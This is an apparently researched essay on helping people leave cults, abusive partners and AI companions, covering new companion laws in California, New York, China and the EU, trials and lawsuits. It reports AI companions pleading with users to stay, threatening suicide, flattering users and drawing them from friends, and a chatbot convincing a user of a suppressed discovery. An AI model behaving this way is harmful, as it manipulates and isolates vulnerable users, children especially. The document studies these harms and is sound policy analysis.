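In The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, Suzanne Newcombe, who teaches religious studies, advises relatives to stay in friendly contact, learn about the group and avoid shaming or belittling the member. She warns against telling an enthusiastic recruit that they have joined a cult or been brainwashed. Many groups teach that outsiders can't understand a member's experience, and a relative who uses these words seems to prove the group right.

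Newcombe suggests asking specific questions instead, if possible before the problem arises, such as how much money would be reasonable to spend on the group, or whether it would be acceptable for the group to ask you never to speak to your family again. A recruit who answers these questions early has a standard that the group has had less time to influence. For example, if she initially set a limit of £500, she may notice later that she has spent £5,000.

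She also recommends that members consider protecting their savings or property in case things change. This keeps C lower without requiring anyone to agree that the group is dangerous. Even someone deeply involved may benefit from a little contact at birthdays and Christmas, because they then know there is a friendly person outside the group. Relatives can also suggest other explanations when a group blames an illness on bad karma or treats a reasonable question as a lack of faith.

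The advice fits what researchers know about isolation, and Newcombe's article cites a study in which people who had left said close family bonds outside the group had been important. But this evidence comes from people who left. Families that stay close may also have been closer before anyone joined, or the group may have been less strict about outside contact. No trial shows how many more people leave when their relatives follow this advice.

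Contact with relatives helps only if they support the person's own choice. Khalida's parents, for example, pressed her to return to her violent husband.

### Why leaving is a poor measure of success

The more convincing studies are mostly about help that changed a woman's practical circumstances, such as an advocate who worked with her for weeks, money for rent or a legal right to end her marriage. None of this help required her to first accept someone else's opinion of her partner, and her partner could not easily take it away. The decision aid led more women to leave even though it gave them no money or housing.

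The strength of this evidence varies, and an intervention that succeeds on one measure may not on another. The American decision aid was a clear success if we count only departures, but it had no measurable effect on violence. Divorce reform had only a small effect on how many marriages ended, but counting only departures would miss any fall in violence among couples who stayed together.

Separation can be very dangerous, so counting departures could reward a harmful programme. A service could get excellent results by persuading women to leave at once, without a safe place to go, and put some of them in greater danger. Sullivan and Bybee's advocates, by contrast, worked with women during the weeks after they left the shelter, when many would still have been at risk.

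Leaving a group is seldom as dangerous as leaving an abusive partner, but former members may still have no home, no qualifications and no one to talk to. A fair evaluation of help for people in either situation would track everyone who was offered it, including those who stayed or went back. It would check whether they were safer, had money and friends of their own, and could leave if they wanted to.

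## Safeguards for AI companions and what tests of them show

People who want to leave an AI companion seldom need a shelter or a lawyer, so most proposed safeguards change the companion itself, for example by stopping it from pleading with users to stay or by limiting how long they can talk to it. Legislators have moved faster than researchers, and no trial appears to have followed users long enough to show that any of these safeguards made leaving easier. However, researchers have tested parts of some safeguards in experiments they ran for other reasons.

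Two new American acts go furthest, and both protect only people under 18. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act on 28 October.

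### Accepting a goodbye

The simplest safeguard, having the companion say an ordinary goodbye, has been tested most directly. In the experiment with the companion Jessie, people left much sooner after one than after a hint that Jessie had more to say, though the experiment couldn't show whether they would also come back less often.

New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) bans "emotional appeals" to children, which should cover a companion that says it needs the user to stay. The ban may not cover the hint that kept people talking longest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", because it makes no appeal to emotion. The act also bans replies that "optimize user engagement", but only if they override the companion's safety guardrails.

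Under Adam's Law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A court might decide that a well-timed hint discourages a break, but the wording leaves this uncertain.

A draft of China's rules on human-like AI, which Mayer Brown (2026) summarises, covered adults too. It required companies to provide a convenient way to exit and not to obstruct users who chose to end a session.

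### Messages that call users back

Adam's Law bars companions from sending push notifications to a child's phone unless a parent turns them on. This limits attempts to bring users back more directly than a rule about goodbyes does, since a notification arrives when the user is doing something else. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training its chatbots to start conversations, partly to keep users coming back.

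Nobody seems to have published a trial of turning these messages off. A company could easily run one by turning them off for a random half of its users for three months. If those users came back less often and didn't miss the conversations, the messages would have been prompting visits that people didn't much value. If they came back just as often, the messages would matter less than they appear to.

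### Break reminders and time limits

Laws differ in how they count time, which matters because Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent on chatbots differed from other users in how often they used them, not in how long each session lasted. California's earlier companion law, SB 243, whose text appears in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours if the company knows the user is a minor. China's final rules require a reminder after two hours of continuous use for users of any age, according to Just Security. Adam's Law instead stops a child after one hour in a session or two hours in a day, unless a parent changes the limits.

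The table shows what these rules would do for two people who each spend four hours a day with a companion, assuming that each session counts separately.

| Rule | One four-hour session | Twelve 20-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (known minors) | Reminder after three hours | No reminder |
| China (everyone) | Reminder after two hours | No reminder |
| Adam's Law (children) | Session stops after one hour | Access stops after two hours in total |

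Only the daily limit affects someone who opens the app throughout the day. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours a day with companions from each of three companies.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's reminder for minors. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new limits don't start until 1 July. Unless another law applies, California may require neither the reminder nor the limits during those six months.

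The closest trial of time limits concerns social media, not AI. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let a random group of American smartphone users set daily limits on their own use of apps such as Facebook and Instagram. The limits were optional, yet the group used the apps about 16% less, so many of them evidently wanted to cut down. Paying people to use the apps less for a while also reduced their use after the payments ended, which suggests that their use was partly habit.

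A teenager may react very differently to a limit set by a legislature or a parent than to a self-set one. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but the trial is a weak guide to the effects of imposed limits because the participants had volunteered and mostly used AI for work. Self-set limits look more promising for adults, and companion apps could offer them now.

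### Reminding people that a companion is an AI

New York's earlier companion law requires a notice telling users of every age that they are not talking to a human. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that.

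Most people who are attached to a companion already know it is an AI. The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew that he wasn't real, but the threat still frightened her. In the model of staying, a notice that the companion is an AI helps only if it corrects a mistake about S, O or C. It therefore wouldn't help a user who enjoys the conversations, misses them and has few friends, because the user isn't mistaken about any of that.

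Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the requirement, has a better argument for it. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that "you start to treat it like it is a human". He thinks interruptions disrupt growing attachment. If he is right, the interruption may matter more than the notice's content. A trial could test this by giving some users the notice and others an equally long interruption about something else, such as a message that the chat has been saved.

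The notice may help least with people who believe that their companion is conscious. The law requires it every three hours whether or not the AI is conscious, so they have no reason to treat it as evidence. They might even take it as a sign that the company is hiding the truth. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot had persuaded one user that others were suppressing a discovery.

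Reminders could also make a companion less comforting. In the loneliness experiments described earlier, a chat helped more when people falsely believed that the chatbot was human. This suggests that thinking about the difference makes a chat less comforting, which might matter most to someone who is alone and distressed late at night. But participants held one belief throughout and received no reminders during the chat. Both harms are plausible but lack good direct evidence.

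### Making companions less personal

The new acts also restrict how companions talk to children. New York bans replies suggesting that a companion is alive, feels human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It also bans flattery and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent companions from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, praising a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support.

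These restrictions have more experimental support than reminders do. Kirk and colleagues found that impersonal AI produced less attachment without worsening people's health, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that neutral AI drew people away from friends' advice less than sycophantic AI did. Both trials studied adults getting to know a new system, so they can't show what happens when a teenager's existing companion suddenly becomes impersonal.

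The evidence for restricting memory is weaker. Under Adam's Law, memory between conversations is off by default. New York forbids companions from using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago. But in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, memory made little difference to attachment. Restricting memory might still help over several years, since a user with less shared history has less to lose by leaving the companion.

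New York's act also carries a risk. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the chatbot should probably take that into account on Tuesday. Unlike Adam's Law, the act has no exception for information needed to keep a child safe, so a literal reading would forbid this. The ban on unprompted questions could also stop a chatbot from asking a child who has gone quiet whether she is all right. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says the act leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's attorney general can issue regulations to clarify it.

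### Referral to other people

Most of the laws require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to outside help. New York's earlier law and SB 243 require this for users of any age. Connecticut's SB 5 also covers imminent violence, according to the National Law Review. Under Adam's Law, a company that identifies a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a helpline.

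Some evidence shows that these referrals don't happen reliably. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media found that the chatbot often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. From July 2027, companies in California must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These reports will show how often a notice appeared, but not whether anyone called.

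A crisis referral also comes late, and someone who gradually stops seeing friends may never mention suicide. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for earlier signs in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. It excluded conversations that were only role-play. It found behaviour associated with relying too heavily on an AI for emotional support, a category that includes difficulty disengaging and letting the AI make important judgements, in 63.2% of the conversations, and signs of harm from the relationship in 10.5%.

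These percentages correspond to 72 and 12 conversations. An alert triggered by any sign of overreliance would therefore have interrupted 72 conversations, at least 60 of which (five in six) showed no harm. Some harm, such as a friendship ending, may not have appeared in the chats, but a system that reads only the chats can't detect it.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend a graduated response to patterns that recur or build up. A companion might first ask whether the user has talked to a friend about a problem, and suggest a particular service only if the pattern continues. Open-source language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so detection may be feasible, but nobody has shown that a graduated response would lead users to contact anyone.

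### Exporting a companion and warning of its retirement

Users would lose less by leaving a company if they could take their conversations and their companion's personality to another service. European data protection law already gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided in machine-readable form. That should cover a user's own messages, but it doesn't oblige a company to hand over the model that gave the companion its personality. Neither of the new American acts creates a right to export a companion. Adam's Law requires companies to preserve some conversations in an "exportable form", but only when they indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it.

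The available evidence suggests that export would help only a little with grief. Many users who lost GPT-4o still had their old conversations but felt that the companion had gone. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most of the expected mourning remained even when users could restore the old version of a companion. Export is better understood as protection against a company than as help with leaving a companion, since someone who has tried to give one up could return more easily if they still had everything needed to revive it.

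Even less evidence supports giving users notice before a model is retired. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o for the second time. China's draft rules required companies to handle shutdowns transparently and responsibly, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Longer notice gives users more time to say goodbye and make other plans, but some might spend it talking to the companion more than ever. A company that has to retire a model anyway could randomly assign users two, six or twelve weeks' notice and compare how they were doing several months later.

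### How the laws compare

China published its rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The rules bar companies from indulging users in ways that cause emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. Companies also can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative. The European Union's AI Act covers companions along with other AI systems. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A breach of this ban is much harder to establish than a breach of a rule against pleading.

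| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Reminders and limits | Manipulation and leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (disclosure) | Everyone | People must know they are dealing with an AI | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| New York's earlier law | 5 November 2025 | Everyone | Not-human notice at the start and every three hours | No rule |
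| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Everyone for crisis referral, known minors for reminders | Break reminder every three hours | No rule |
| China's rules | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Break reminder after two hours | Bans inducing dependence and some emotional manipulation |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | 1 January 2027 for companions | Everyone, with extra rules for minors | Disclosure that the companion is an AI | Companies must avoid deceptively human-like behaviour |
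| New York's 2026 act | 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Limits on memory | Bans emotional appeals, flattery and encouraging secrecy or isolation |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | One hour a session, two hours a day, no notifications | Companions must not discourage breaks or ask for money to keep the relationship going |

New York's ban on encouraging children to isolate themselves and California's ban on soliciting payments to maintain the relationship come closest to addressing the mechanisms that keep people in high-demand groups and abusive relationships. These state laws give American adults little beyond a notice and a crisis referral.

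New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of the new act, while under Adam's Law public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. Adam's Law also lets families sue over actual harm, but if the harm is emotional, they must show serious emotional distress, so a child who had slowly lost her friends might not qualify.

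### What the lawsuits have decided

No court has yet ruled that a company is liable for making an AI companion too hard to leave. Nguyen and colleagues recount the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from other activities and then died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parties later settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding of liability.

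Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology, so the technology may outlast the company.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to build dependency. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Texas sued on 23 October, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*.

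The courts have not ruled on these allegations. Even if the states win on their main claim, the result might be more honest advertising rather than a chatbot that is easier to leave, because a company can describe a companion accurately and still design it to send pleading messages when users try to leave.

Regulators have so far acted mostly on other grounds. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025 for failings in age checks, transparency and its legal basis for using people's data. Three organisations had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in January 2025 about Replika's marketing and how it sold upgrades.

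### Objections to the new rules

Adults have a strong claim to choose their own company, including AI companions. Many of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought a romance with an AI had improved their lives. Someone who would still choose an AI companion if they had good alternatives and nothing to lose by leaving isn't trapped. A rule that makes the companion colder only takes away something that person values.

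New York's and California's new acts try not to restrict adults, but companies have to know which users are adults. In New York, a company can offer the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, so an adult who wants a companion with opinions will have to pass an age check. Adam's Law lets a company skip the check if it gives every user the protections meant for children, but adults could then face the one-hour and two-hour limits.

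Age checks create records that a thief or a prosecutor might want, and a record that someone uses a romantic companion could be especially embarrassing. New York requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. Companies must also offer at least one method that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. These rules reduce the risk, but users still have to trust companies to delete the information.

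Restrictions on what a chatbot can say also raise questions about free speech. The judge in the *Garcia* case was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech, and because the case settled, no higher court will rule on the question in it. New York's ban on presenting "personal opinions" to minors seems especially vulnerable to challenge because, read literally, it would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old which of two novels it prefers. A limit on notifications is easier to defend because it restricts when a company can contact a child, not what the chatbot says.

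In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York business group, argues that an earlier version of the act was so broad that it would in effect have banned minors from useful tools. That could still happen if companies decide that excluding minors is cheaper than complying. Some teenagers would lose a homework helper, and others might move to an app that ignores the law.

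The rules could also cause the kind of loss they are meant to prevent. New York's act takes effect on 1 January, about nine weeks after the governor signed it. A companion that has told a lonely 15-year-old for a year that it loves her will then have to stop claiming feelings and stop using information about her. Replika's users went through a similar change in February 2023. The act doesn't require companies to warn children or help them through the change, though companies could easily give them a few weeks' notice and the name of someone to talk to.

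### A list of rules or a duty of care?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for narrower rules on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She favours more research, parental controls and measures for conversations about suicide. She opposes age checks for everyone and would instead let parents mark a device as a child's, so that the device signals to apps that its user is underage. She also opposes legal time limits, warning labels and bans, and thinks that legislators are copying measures that failed to make social media safer.

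This would protect adults' privacy far better than universal checks, but it depends on parents, and a teenager whose parents pay little attention may be more likely to turn to an AI companion. Ambrose also warns against making sycophancy a scapegoat. Experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues suggest that it deserves more concern than Ambrose gives it, since a few conversations with a flattering AI changed whom people wanted to ask for advice.

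Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a *duty of care* that would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for it and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards.

Unlike a list of banned tactics, a duty of care can cover a tactic nobody thought to include. If a company's own tests showed that curiosity hooks kept children up at night, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the law banned only emotional appeals. But a company needs to know what counts as reasonable care, and courts might take years to decide. In the meantime, a cautious company could block all emotional conversation, and a reckless one could change nothing until it was sued. The duty would also work badly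 for slow harms, which are hard to prove.

Adam's Law combines the two approaches by setting specific defaults and requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of each new companion. Independent audits begin by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption covers many of the small companion apps that depend most on a few devoted users. The combination still seems better than either approach alone, if someone outside the companies measures whether children are better off and the legislature drops the rules that don't help.

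### Help that has no counterpart yet

Almost all of these safeguards rely on the company that benefits when the user stays. An abused woman can have an advocate who works for her, but nobody offers a comparable service to someone who wants to leave an AI companion and has no one else to spend the evening with. Crisis lines and the online forums where people try to quit together are independent of the companies, but crisis lines exist for emergencies, and the forums depend on volunteers who may be struggling themselves.

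Abused women can use online decision aids, but no equivalent has been tested for users of AI companions either. A private website could ask users what they value, how their friendships have changed and what happens when they try to stop using the companion, then suggest a plan. It would be cheap to build and could reach adults, whom the new American laws mostly leave out. Some users would probably decide to keep the companion and see more of their friends, which could be a good result.

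Relatives and partners of companion users have little guidance. Families of people in high-demand groups are advised to stay in friendly contact and avoid ridicule. The same advice may apply to companion users, but nobody has tested it with them, and it is hard to follow if the user keeps the companion secret.

A trial of independent support could recruit heavy users of AI companions who say they want to cut down. Half would work with an advocate for ten weeks to rebuild friendships, find things to do and get treatment if they needed it, while the others would receive written advice. The researchers would follow everyone for at least a year, including people who kept using their companion or went back to it, and ask whether they had someone else to turn to and could stop using it when they wanted.
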